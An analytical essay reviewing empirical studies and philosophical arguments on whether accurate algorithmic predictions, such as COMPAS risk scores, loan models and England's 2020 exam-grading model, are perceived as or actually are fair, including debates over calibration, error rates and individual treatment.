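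Newman and colleagues conclude that people think algorithms rely on less accurate information, by which they mean incomplete information. This sense of accuracy is closer to Leventhal's rule about correct information than to the share of predictions that come true. They did not tell participants how accurate the managers' or the algorithm's predictions were, so some may have expected the algorithm to choose worse employees.

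The paper also mentions a real case at Google. Managers proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion decisions and could show that these were more efficient and just as accurate, but the engineers rejected them. However, the engineers would have given up decisions of their own, so they may have been protecting their influence rather than anyone's right to individual treatment.

### What people say is missing

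For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in a small British city, asking them to think aloud about fictional cases. In each case, a computer had refused somebody a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, frozen a bank account, or moved a passenger off an overbooked flight.

Participants wanted individual treatment in nearly every sense of the term. Some wanted decisions to draw on more facts about the person. One of them said that "the bank ought to know a bit more about you" and also complained that there was no sense of negotiation. Others objected when someone lost out because of gender or place of birth, which people do not choose. Several rejected statistical inference about people altogether. The participant whose words became the paper's title was reacting to a man's 20% chance of success, which seemed not to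 be based on his actual ability.

Few of these complaints were about prejudice or about one group doing worse than another. Participants also accepted some predictions. One agreed with refusing a loan to a man with existing debts because he had already shown that he could not repay them. This is still a generalisation, since some people with debts repay their next loan, but it is based on the man's own conduct. Participants also found a refusal easier to accept when the applicant could have done something differently, such as asking for a smaller loan.

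Others objected less. One participant thought that a computer just does what it is supposed to do, and that its decision is "statistically fair" as long as its inferences are accurate. This resembles the delegation argument. But the same participant doubted that a woman in another case deserved her result, because she had made no poor decisions that led to it. Another participant said that a man deserved his outcome given how the model worked, but that a court of law would need to know his circumstances. So people may consider both accuracy and individual circumstances when judging the same case.

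Binns and colleagues then tested whether the way a decision is explained affects how fair it seems. In one example, an insurer refuses Sarah its cheapest price and tells her about Claire, a similar customer who had an accident. In an experiment, 65 people compared several explanations of the same decision. Citing a similar customer lowered fairness ratings most consistently, especially compared with explaining what Sarah would need to change. Mentioning Claire makes it obvious that Sarah is charged more because of what somebody else did, even though the other explanations may describe the same model.

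But when 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation, the kind they saw made hardly any difference. Most real applicants receive a single explanation, so they may not notice how much a decision about them depends on data about strangers. Binns and colleagues also warn that the cases were hypothetical and that they recruited the interviewees in an affluent university city.

### How much accuracy would people give up?

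Wells comes closest to separating individual treatment from accuracy because he kept the probability at 80% and changed only the evidence. McKinlay varied the probability but always used statistical evidence. Newman's team varied the decision-maker and the type of information without stating how accurate the decisions were, and Binns's team varied the explanations.

None of these studies asked people how much accuracy they would give up, but the amount can be estimated from Wells's results. Participants who read about the traffic thought that a verdict against the Blue Bus Company had an 80% chance of being correct, so a verdict in its favour had a 20% chance. About 92% of them decided in its favour, which means giving up 60 percentage points of expected accuracy. Even if participants thought it much worse to blame an innocent company than to leave the dog's owner without compensation, that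 would not explain why most of those who read about the attendant were willing to take the same risk of blaming an innocent company.

Applying this figure to loans or jobs would be a mistake. Managers in the dog-labelling experiment by Estornell's team preferred the most accurate algorithm even though it used parents' income, but a wrongly rejected applicant lost very little. A verdict also carries blame, unlike a rejection for a small job. Researchers could measure how much accuracy people would give up for a hearing in bail decisions by offering them a choice between a model without a hearing and a judge with one, then lowering the judge's accuracy until they switched to the model.

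### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020, England had to choose between a statistical model and individual judgments to grade students, after the government cancelled school exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked their students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, was concerned that teachers would be too generous, so it used a model to work out how many of each grade a school should receive. The model relied mainly on the school's results in previous years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. Ofqual then assigned the grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

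The ranking described the individual student, but the grades available depended largely on earlier students' results, which no current student could change. An outstanding student at a school that rarely got top grades could come first in the class and still have little chance of a top grade. In very small classes, where the statistics were unreliable, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades.

The results for A-levels, the exams that English universities use for admission, came out on 13 August. Almost 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days later the government gave everyone the teacher's grade unless the model's was higher.

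Nationally, the model's results looked plausible. Under the model, about 28% of entries received an A or higher, compared with about 25% in 2019. After the reversal, about 38% did. Students had probably not improved that much in a year, so many of the teachers' grades must have been higher than exams would have produced. Nobody can say which ones, because the exams never took place. A student who lost a university place could not prove that the model was wrong, just as Daniel cannot prove that he would have attended his trial.

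Self-interest explains much of the public reaction, so the reaction is not clear evidence that people prefer individual judgment to statistical accuracy. The reversal raised many grades and lowered none. We do not know how students would have reacted if teachers had graded more harshly than the model. Many people also objected that the model favoured private schools, which had more small classes and so kept more of their teachers' generous grades. That complaint is about the treatment of groups, and a student could make it without objecting to statistical judgments.

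### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan want the law to protect people like Daniel. They propose that decision-makers should not presume that a rule learned from data fits a particular person, however accurate it is on average. Before harming someone on the basis of such a rule, decision-makers should take reasonable care to check that the person is not an exception, and take more care when the harm would be greater. One reason they give is scale. If one employer misjudges an unusual applicant, another may not, but software used by every employer can reject that applicant everywhere.

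A correct decision can still violate a person's right to be treated as an individual. If a court sentenced people by flipping a coin, some of the sentences would be correct, but the court would have wronged those defendants too, because a coin is no basis for a sentence. A court can also respect the right and still make mistakes.

Cen and Raghavan would judge a decision by how individualised it is, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. They distinguish between uncertainty that more information could reduce and uncertainty that nobody can remove in advance. In Daniel's case, a letter or an attendance record could reduce some of the uncertainty, so the court should look for them before it jails him. But he might fall ill on the morning of the trial, and nobody can find that out beforehand. Cen and Raghavan imagine a court deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because of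 a prediction that it will commit murder. Even if the prediction used everything anyone could know at birth, the outcome would still be too uncertain to justify the harm.

They suggest enforcing the right through a procedure modelled on American disparate impact cases. A person would first show that the decision-maker had neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. Daniel, for example, would not have to prove that he would have turned up. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would take too many resources or cause disproportionate harm to others, and the person could then propose a practical alternative.

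A sceptic could answer that a well-chosen threshold already accounts for much of the harm to the defendant and the uncertainty of the prediction. Under Corbett-Davies and Goel's rule, the threshold is higher when detention would harm the defendant more, and the uncertainty is included because the risk is a probability. If detention is worthwhile above a 50% risk, a score of 70% seems enough to justify it.

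But the court cannot use the threshold to decide whether to look for more facts first. In the example with the letters, looking for them prevents 18 wrongful detentions but leads to 14 wrongful releases. The right would make the court responsible for looking, whereas at present the defendant often has to show that something is missing. The court still would not know when to stop, though, because Cen and Raghavan deliberately leave open how to measure harm, and without such a measure nobody can determine how much certainty is enough.

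Organisations already make some exceptions, but often only those they have thought of in advance. Kiviat, Greene and Yoon studied software that screens tenants and, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, found exceptions built into the rules themselves. Kiviat told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this leaves out people whose circumstances are too rare or too hard for executives to anticipate. For example, a landlord's software might have a rule to ignore debt from a medical emergency, but a tenant with a good but unusual explanation would still need to reach a person with the authority to act on it.

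## Do people know how accurate the model is, and does learning more change their verdict?

Albach and Wright found that beliefs about accuracy usually predict people's fairness judgments better than anything else they measured. But most people with such beliefs about a bank's or a court's software have never seen how often it is right. If they are badly mistaken, we can learn little about the software from their acceptance of its decisions.

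### Guessing how often a model is right

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) compared what people expected of a statistical model with how well it performed. In five studies, participants forecast real outcomes and chose whether their bonus should depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. In the largest, 1,036 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the ranks of US states, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. Some chose without seeing any forecasts, while others first worked through ten states and saw their own forecast, the model's and the true rank for each.

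| | Expected, no forecasts seen | Expected, after seeing both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: ranks exactly right, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Model: average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Participant: ranks exactly right, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Participant: average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Workers who had not seen the model work expected it to make five times as many perfect forecasts as it did, but their guess about its average error was nearly right. Those who had seen it work estimated the number of perfect forecasts more accurately but the average error less accurately. So people who tell a researcher that an algorithm is "very accurate" may mean that it is exactly right most of the time or only that it is rarely far off.

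In another of the studies, about business school students, people with no experience of the model expected 47% of its forecasts to fall within five percentile points of a student's true standing. About 18% did, judging by the bonuses the model would have earned.

Seeing the model's mistakes also reduced people's confidence in it more than seeing their own mistakes reduced their confidence in themselves. In the airline study, average confidence in the model was 3.75 out of 5 among workers who had seen no forecasts and 3.36 among those who had seen both the model's and their own. Confidence in their own forecasts was about 2.9 in both groups, although their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Most people who were equally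 confident in the model and the human chose the human.

Dietvorst and colleagues did not ask anyone about fairness, but Mok's team found that fairness ratings of a loan model fell after its first visible mistake, so the loss of confidence probably extends to judgments of fairness. Most people affected by real systems never see such mistakes, because nobody learns what a detained defendant or a refused loan applicant would have done if released or given the loan. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to use an algorithm when they can't see its errors, so a system may keep the public's acceptance because its mistakes are hidden.

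Some of the distrust also resembles the demand for individual treatment. Participants thought a person was better than the model at treating students individually, but not at treating states individually.

### COMPAS against people on the internet

According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), officials had used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders since 1998. Anyone who accepts its scores because they are accurate presumably thinks they are better than an untrained person's guess. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether they are, using 400 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, with their age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within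 two years.

The workers were right 62% of the time on average and COMPAS 65%. A simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Since 48% of the defendants had reoffended, someone who always answered "no" would have been right 52% of the time.

*Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that several commentators have cited the study to argue that such instruments are no more accurate than laypeople. This matters in American courts because they admit expert testimony only if it helps the judge or jury decide the facts, and testimony that adds nothing to common sense does not help.

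That conclusion is too broad. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result on the same data, but the existing tools beat people on three other datasets. The original study had made the task unusually easy to learn by telling workers after every guess whether they were right, which judges seldom find out. Lin and colleagues gave this feedback to only some of their 645 participants. The table shows accuracy for two of the four datasets, both from Broward County.

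| Outcome | Share with the outcome | People, with feedback | People, no feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

People without feedback greatly overestimated the risk of violence, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare it was.

A rule that predicts no violence from anybody is right 89% of the time, as often as COMPAS in the second row. A correct accuracy figure can therefore mislead people who don't know the base rate. Lin and colleagues also compared how well participants and risk tools ranked people by risk. In data from a southwestern state, participants without feedback read 15 facts about each person. The half they rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with about 50% for a random half. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R,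 an established risk tool, contained 74%.

So the tools do predict more accurately than laypeople, at least when there is a lot of information to combine. But neither team tested judges, so these experiments don't show whether COMPAS is more accurate than a judge.

### A personality score and a bookshelf

Personality scores are harder to check than predictions of rearrest, because no single later event shows whether a score was right. Reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting tested software from Retorio, a Munich startup, that uses videos of job applicants to score them on five personality traits. Inverse's *a bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes how the scores could change when an applicant put on glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf.

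A bookshelf in the background doesn't make an applicant more conscientious, so if two videos that differ only in the bookshelf get different scores, at least one score is wrong. The software may still be useful, since even a noisy measure can be related to how well people do a job. To find out, an employer would have to score a large group of applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and later compare the scores with how well the people hired did their jobs.

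The test still casts some doubt on the belief that computers ignore appearances. Someone who believes this could accept a rejection by such software as fair without any evidence that the software measures what it should.

### A good result for oneself

In the dog-labelling experiment by Estornell's team, giving people the true accuracy figures did not clearly make the more accurate algorithms seem fairer to rejected applicants. Other researchers have given people figures about groups, and found that people's own results can matter more than those figures.

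In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told Mechanical Turk workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Workers read about how the developers had built the algorithm and saw its error rates by gender, age and race. The researchers then told each worker whether they had passed, but had assigned the results at random.

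In half of the conditions, the error rate was about 6% for every group. In the other half, it differed by gender (2.6% for men and 10.7% for women) and by race (0.7% for white people and roughly 6% to 14% for other racial groups). Among the 579 workers analysed, the unequal error rates lowered fairness ratings by 0.40 points on a 7-point scale, while failing lowered them by 1.03 points.

Self-interest is the natural explanation, but a result is also evidence about accuracy. Most of the workers had expected to pass. Someone who does good work and then fails has a reason to think that the algorithm makes mistakes, and the questions behind the fairness rating included whether the process would make mistakes and whether it would lead to great hiring decisions. This can't easily explain the whole effect, because failing also lowered the ratings of workers who had expected to fail. (At least one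 of these, a woman over 54, had expected it because of the algorithm's bias and not because of her work.)

The comparison between 1.03 and 0.40 also depends on the error rates that Wang and colleagues chose, and a wider gap between those rates might have had a larger effect. The table also didn't show which kind of error it counted, so workers could not tell whether women were wrongly failing or wrongly passing.

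Information about how the algorithm was made had almost no effect on fairness ratings. Workers were told whether the developers were in-house or outsourced, whether the model followed expert rules or learned from data, whether staff reviewed its decisions, and whether the organisation published details about it. Together these facts explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. However, unequal error rates lowered the ratings more when the organisation published details about the algorithm.

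### Reading the error rates

If self-interest drives these judgments, women should object more than men to an algorithm that favours men. In Wang's study, women did not react significantly more strongly than men to the unequal error rates. *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* (Utz, 2024) tested this in two experiments, with 594 and 399 participants who imagined applying for a large loan. Participants saw what percentage of each group had mistakenly received a loan they could not repay. In the first experiment, the biased algorithm made this mistake for 10.8% of men and 6.2% of women, or for 10.8% of married people and 6.2% of single people. In the second, the figures were 12.8% for men and 4.2% for women. The unbiased algorithm made it for just over 8% of each group.

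Women and men rated the algorithm that favoured men about equally discriminatory, with each sex's average between 5 and 5.3 out of 7 in both experiments. But women rated the *unbiased* algorithm about half a point more discriminatory than men did, although in the second experiment the overall pattern was statistically clear only among people who had understood the figures. Utz suggests that women may assume that algorithms often discriminate against them. If so, equal error rates did not change that belief.

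The unequal figures made the algorithm seem more discriminatory overall, but did not significantly change people's views on whether an algorithm should be allowed to make these decisions. One reason is that many people misread the figures. In the first experiment, 47% of those who saw the figures favouring men recognised this, while 29% thought the algorithm favoured women. Only 30% of those who saw equal figures said it treated everyone equally. The mistake is understandable, because people may not see getting a loan they cannot repay as being favoured.

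The second experiment had a simpler table and a larger gap, and 77% of those who saw the unequal figures understood them. When Utz looked only at people who had understood the figures, they did rate the biased algorithm as less permissible than the unbiased one (3.2 versus 3.6 out of 7). She had not planned this comparison, and people who read statistics correctly may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that error rates can change the verdict of people who understand them. Wang's workers had to answer quiz questions about the algorithm correctly before they could continue, so even the 0.40-point effect comes from unusually careful readers. The effect would probably be smaller if a bank simply published a table on its website.

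### Explaining where the bias comes from

People may need an explanation more than statistics. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, gave 716 Americans a story about a hiring algorithm that scored black applicants lower than white applicants with similar qualifications. Half first read two paragraphs about racial discrimination in American hiring. Separately, some read that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions, and others read this along with a warning that it would repeat any biases in those decisions.

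On average, neither kind of information changed how fair people thought the algorithm was. But information about the history of discrimination moved white participants' ratings and everyone else's in opposite directions. The table shows average ratings of how fair the scores were, on a scale from −3 to 3, calculated from the paper's regression.

| | No history | History of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
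| White participants | −1.32 | −1.59 |
| All other participants | −1.56 | −1.17 |

Surprisingly, the second row shows that people in the groups harmed by discrimination became *less* critical of an algorithm that discriminated against black applicants. Lima and colleagues suggest that reading about biased people made the algorithm look objective by comparison. They did not test this, but it would fit the experiments in which people treat a computer as protection against other people's prejudice. Only 127 of the 344 people in the second group were black, and almost as many were Asian, though the researchers got similar results when they divided the participants more finely.

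The explanation of how algorithms learn increased people's understanding that algorithms can perpetuate bias. But only white participants changed their verdict. They rated both the fairness of the scores and their own trust lower after the explicit warning about repeated bias.

This experiment made it hard for any explanation to change people's ratings. Everybody had already read that equally qualified black applicants got lower scores, and the average rating was well below zero whatever else they read. Knowing *why* the algorithm discriminates may add little for someone who already knows that it does. An explanation could matter more to people who, like most applicants, have seen no disparity and assume the computer is neutral, but this experiment included no such people.

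### Fairness explanations and parole

People who use a model's advice could also learn about its bias as they make each decision. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 Americans without legal expertise decide whether to grant parole, using profiles based on the COMPAS data. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the AI was against one race and which features contributed to that bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations and charts, balancing them so that following them gave no advantage.

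Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions, but the racial gaps in people's decisions shrank. If a denial of parole counts as a positive, the average gap in false positive rates between black and white candidates was 40 percentage points when people worked alone, 20 when they saw recommendations and 17 when they also saw the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

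The study's design gives strong reason to doubt the reported improvement. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and the researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction. If someone with no racial bias tossed a coin for every candidate, the false positive rate for each race in the first condition would be based on only two people, and the average gap would be 37.5 points. The gap would be about 27 points with recommendations, where each rate is based on four people, and about 20 with charts, where it is based on eight. Chance alone would therefore produce much of the reported improvement. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the coin-toss figures are too close to the reported ones to dismiss. Giving everyone the same number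 of decisions in each condition would settle whether chance explains the improvement.

The share of denials that were correct also rose, from 45% to 63%. But half of the candidates reoffended, so if 60% of all decisions were right, more than half of all denials must have been right. The 45% can be lower than that because it is an average of individual participants' rates, some of which probably rest on very few denials.

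Even a real improvement in decisions would not show that people thought the procedure was fairer, because participants rated their confidence and the system's ease of use, but not how fair it seemed. Confidence hardly changed, and the usability score fell from 73 out of 100 with plain recommendations to 65 with the charts.

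## Is an accurate prediction thereby fair?

People who hold the lay view in its strongest form would say that nobody has grounds for complaint if a model is accurate and everyone it affects knows this. Several philosophers and statisticians defend the more careful view that a fair prediction gets people's risks right whatever group they belong to, and that unequal error rates do not by themselves show unfairness. Judges have given accuracy less weight, and in some cases have banned a decision even though they accepted that the prediction behind it was correct on average.

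### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden looks for a prediction method that nobody could call unfair, then checks which statistical criteria it meets. If an obviously fair method fails a criterion, the criterion cannot be necessary for fairness.

In Hedden's example, each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. Each person is then randomly assigned to room A or room B, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on the label as the risk score and predict heads if it is above 50%. This method does not use the room assignments, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

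Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Coins predicted to land heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
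| Predictive value | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Accuracy | 16 of 20 = 80% | 12 of 20 = 60% |

The scores are calibrated, since 75% of the coins labelled 75% land heads, and so on for every label. But the method fails the other ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, including equal error rates, equal predictive value and demographic parity. The base rates are equal, so the criteria can conflict even without the different base rates that caused the conflict over COMPAS. Here they conflict because most of the coins in room A have a chance of heads far from 50%, which makes them easier to predict.

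Hedden concludes that calibration is the only one of the eleven statistical criteria that fairness might require. The argument in favor of calibration is that if a score of 70% corresponded to a 70% risk for men but a 50% risk for women, anyone who took the scores at face value would treat men and women differently because of their sex.

This still differs from the lay view. Hedden thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and the argument is about predictions rather than the decisions people base on them. It also doesn't make accuracy the test of fairness, since the method Hedden considers fair is correct for 80% of the people in one room and 60% in the other.

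One objection is that race affects people's opportunities and behaviour in ways that a randomly assigned room does not. Hedden agrees, but replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. That is correct if the criterion is supposed to hold for any two groups. But someone could require equal error rates only between groups with a history of oppression, and an example about people randomly assigned to rooms cannot refute that.

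### What Emily's score means

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that the case for calibration also fails, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. In one of Hu's examples, a model gives a score of 8, meant to indicate an 80% risk, to equal numbers of people of each combination of race, sex and age. Among people with this score, 80% of black people have the outcome, as do 80% of white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds. But the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

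Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% based on the figures for white people, 67.5% based on those for women, and 70% based on those for white women of her age. If a bank refuses everyone above 75%, the choice of group determines whether Emily gets her loan. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Knowing that the scores are calibrated by race does not help the bank solve it, unless race is the right group to use for every applicant. In that case, learning an applicant's age or sex would never be a reason to change the estimate.

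Checking more groups cannot remove the problem completely, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can define a group that contains only the people it is wrong about, and the scores will not be calibrated for that group.

Hu's argument refutes the common claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for any two people. It is weaker as an objection to using calibration to find faults. The model in the example scores women too high, and checking its calibration by sex would reveal this. Hu allows that calibration might be justified in some other way, but says that *multicalibration*, which checks many overlapping groups together, helps only insofar as it comes closer to solving the reference class problem. Coming closer would still matter to Emily, whose estimated risk would fall from 80% to 70%.

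### Matching base rates, or matching predictive values

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022), the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a looser requirement, that differences between two groups' average scores should match differences between their base rates. For instance, it would be unfair to score white loan applicants as much safer than black applicants if the white applicants did not default much less often. Fully calibrated scores always meet this requirement, because each group's average score equals its base rate, but uncalibrated scores can meet it too.

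Hu describes Eva's example about car insurance. Among drivers with a score of 5%, the true risk is 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones, so the score overstates the risk more for old drivers. Among drivers with a score of 10%, the error favours the old drivers. The two errors cancel out, and Eva considers the algorithm fair. Hu objects that an old driver with good credit still pays too much, and is not helped by the fact that old drivers with bad credit pay too little.

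The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions another part of Eva's view, that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if they are not. Airports scan everybody's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden. Most people think that is fair, and might well object if airports scanned only the bags of high-risk passengers.

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends equal predictive value as the only formal test of whether a procedure is fair. A false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flags, but a bank deciding on loans does not yet know who those people are, only whom the model has flagged. Hinsch therefore argues that the bank should ask how often flags are wrong and whether that rate is the same in each group.

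Some people know more than the institution. Hinsch imagines an airline passenger who knows he has no bomb and can therefore work out his risk of a false alarm from the false positive rate. Hinsch replies that security staff cannot be required to always act on what passengers know about themselves. Another argument for a single test is practical. If several incompatible criteria were equally valid, companies could pick whichever suited their business and tell regulators they had met a fairness standard.

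This is a good answer to the claim that unequal false positive rates prove discrimination, but Hedden's coins are a counterexample to Hinsch's own test. A prediction of heads is right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. No coin in room B has more than a 60% chance of heads, so the only way to equalize the predictive values is to make the predictions in room A worse. That would mean predicting heads for about four people in room A whose coins have a 12.5% chance of heads, without helping anyone in room B. The same can happen with any two groups in which risk is distributed differently. Hinsch does not require exact equality, but a tolerance wide enough to allow 75% and 60% would also allow a good deal of real bias.

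### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel's single risk threshold avoids these comparisons because people with similar risks get similar decisions. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), which Goel co-wrote, applies such a threshold to diabetes screening. It uses health data on 18,000 American adults and assumes, following earlier medical research, that screening is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%.

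A model that ignored race underestimated the risk for Asian, black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. For example, it estimated a 1.15% risk for 30-year-old Asian patients of a certain weight and height, too low for screening, when their true risk was close to 2%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have had screening that was not worth the trouble.

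Once the model included race, the researchers compared three policies.

| Policy | Threshold for white patients | Threshold for Asian patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 1.5% | 1.5% | 76% of white and 93% of Asian patients screened |
| Equal screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% | about 85% of each group screened |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.7% of diabetics missed in each group |

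Both policies that equalise results screen white patients who don't need it and miss Asian patients who do, which leaves people in both groups worse off than under the single threshold. In screening, this is hard for defenders of equal rates to answer, because the patient who takes the test is also the one who benefits.

Bail and lending differ from screening in this respect. A court that detains someone harms that person to protect others, and a bank sets its lending threshold to make money. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of algorithmic fairness build in the decision-maker's interests, because they count only departures from profit maximization as bias. Kasy prefers to ask how automated decisions change people's welfare.

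A single threshold also does not fully settle how to divide a limited resource. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city with a budget of $10,000 for free rides to court, where black residents live further away and their rides cost more. Maximizing court appearances produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to black residents. Giving them half of the rides produces 710. The researchers say that neither policy is the one correct choice. Many people would probably give up 20 appearances for the more equal split, and better predictions would not show that they were wrong.

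### Knowing less about some people

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that predictive value is the wrong kind of measure for fairness because it concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what to do. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which can show how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. If a court accepts many wrongful detentions of black defendants to avoid one wrongful release, but does not do so for white defendants, it is treating the freedom of black defendants as less important.

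Hedden's coin example shows that such a ratio can mislead. The false positive rate is three times the false negative rate in room A and equal to it in room B, although everyone faced the same threshold. This does not refute Hellman, who says only that a difference in this ratio between groups is a reason to suspect unfairness. She also thinks more accurate algorithms would reduce the problem, and that developers often fail to build them because they wrongly assume the law never lets them use race.

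According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and developers could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for the advantaged group. On their view, whether a gap in accuracy matters depends on facts about the society in which people use the model, especially whether past injustice caused the gap.

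A change to Hedden's example shows that calibrated scores can be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose room B contains the same coins as room A, but somebody has thrown away the labels in room B. The best available score for everyone in that room is now 50%. These scores are calibrated, because 10 of the 20 coins land heads, but predictions based on them are right only half the time, compared with 80% in room A. If a prize depended on the prediction, the people in room B with 75% coins would have no way to show that they deserved it. They would have a legitimate complaint if new labels were cheap and nobody had bothered to print them.

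Hinsch notes that computer assessments of cognitive ability often predict women's job performance less accurately than men's, and that there is less data on successful women because fewer have held senior positions. Lazar and Stone's condition would require an employer to collect better data if it reasonably could. It would not require the employer to make predictions about men less accurate to match those about women. Respondents in the cancer study by Tong's team also disliked making predictions worse for one group to match another's.

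### Accurate predictions in an unjust society

One objection is that accurate predictions compound injustice, a problem that better data cannot fix. In Hellman's version, it is wrong to use an earlier injustice, or its effects, as a reason to make the victim even worse off. If women who have suffered domestic abuse die earlier on average, a life insurer that charges them more for this reason is predicting correctly but also adding to the harm the abuser did.

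Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong. In another of Hellman's cases, a state refuses early release to prisoners because they were abused as children. Eidelson imagines that the state instead uses a personality test to predict violence, and that one prisoner fails it because childhood abuse changed his personality. He thinks the state owes this prisoner the same as anyone else who is equally dangerous, equally responsible and equally badly off. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the state is not exploiting the abuse. Hellman replied that their intuitions may simply differ.

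Eidelson's own objection concerns the later effects of accurate selection. When people of one race or sex hold most of the good positions, employers start to treat race or sex as a sign of ability. Members of the excluded group then have less reason to acquire skills that nobody will reward, which makes the employers' generalisation more accurate. Eidelson calls this *patterned inequality* and thinks that accurate selection keeps it going, because people who had worse opportunities in the past will on average be less qualified now.

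This objection would apply even if an employer knew for certain which applicants would do best. Prediction makes the problem worse, because disadvantaged applicants who would do very well often have little in common with people who succeeded earlier, and so look less promising.

According to Eidelson, selection by accurate prediction might be fair to each person and still be bad for society, in which case it should be limited anyway. But his argument depends on whether the limit reduces inequality. If a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, inequality could grow, and Eidelson would then prefer the original criteria.

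### The prediction, the decision and the right to decide

Defenders of accurate models often fail to distinguish between the claims that a prediction is accurate, that the decision based on it is justified, and that the institution is entitled to decide this way. Hedden separates the first two. If an accurate prediction leads to an unjust result, the best remedy may be to change the decision or the conditions that produced the risk, rather than the prediction.

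In bail decisions, even a perfectly calibrated risk prediction may not justify detaining someone. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents considered even a short stay in jail so harmful that detention would be justified only for someone with an extremely high risk of committing a serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such people.

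A prediction may also be about the wrong thing. Narayanan imagines two students who are equally likely to drop out of college, one struggling with the work and one leaving to run a well-funded startup. Only the struggling student would gain much from extra tutoring. To allocate tutoring well, the college needs to know how much it would help each student, which it cannot learn from a more accurate forecast of who will leave.

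Narayanan asks whether courts should use COMPAS at all, even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. Courts would still be using it to jail people for crimes they had not yet committed. Some legal philosophers object that this fails to respect defendants as people who can choose to obey the law. Narayanan doesn't take a side, but reducing the error rate or making it equal across racial groups would not resolve the question.

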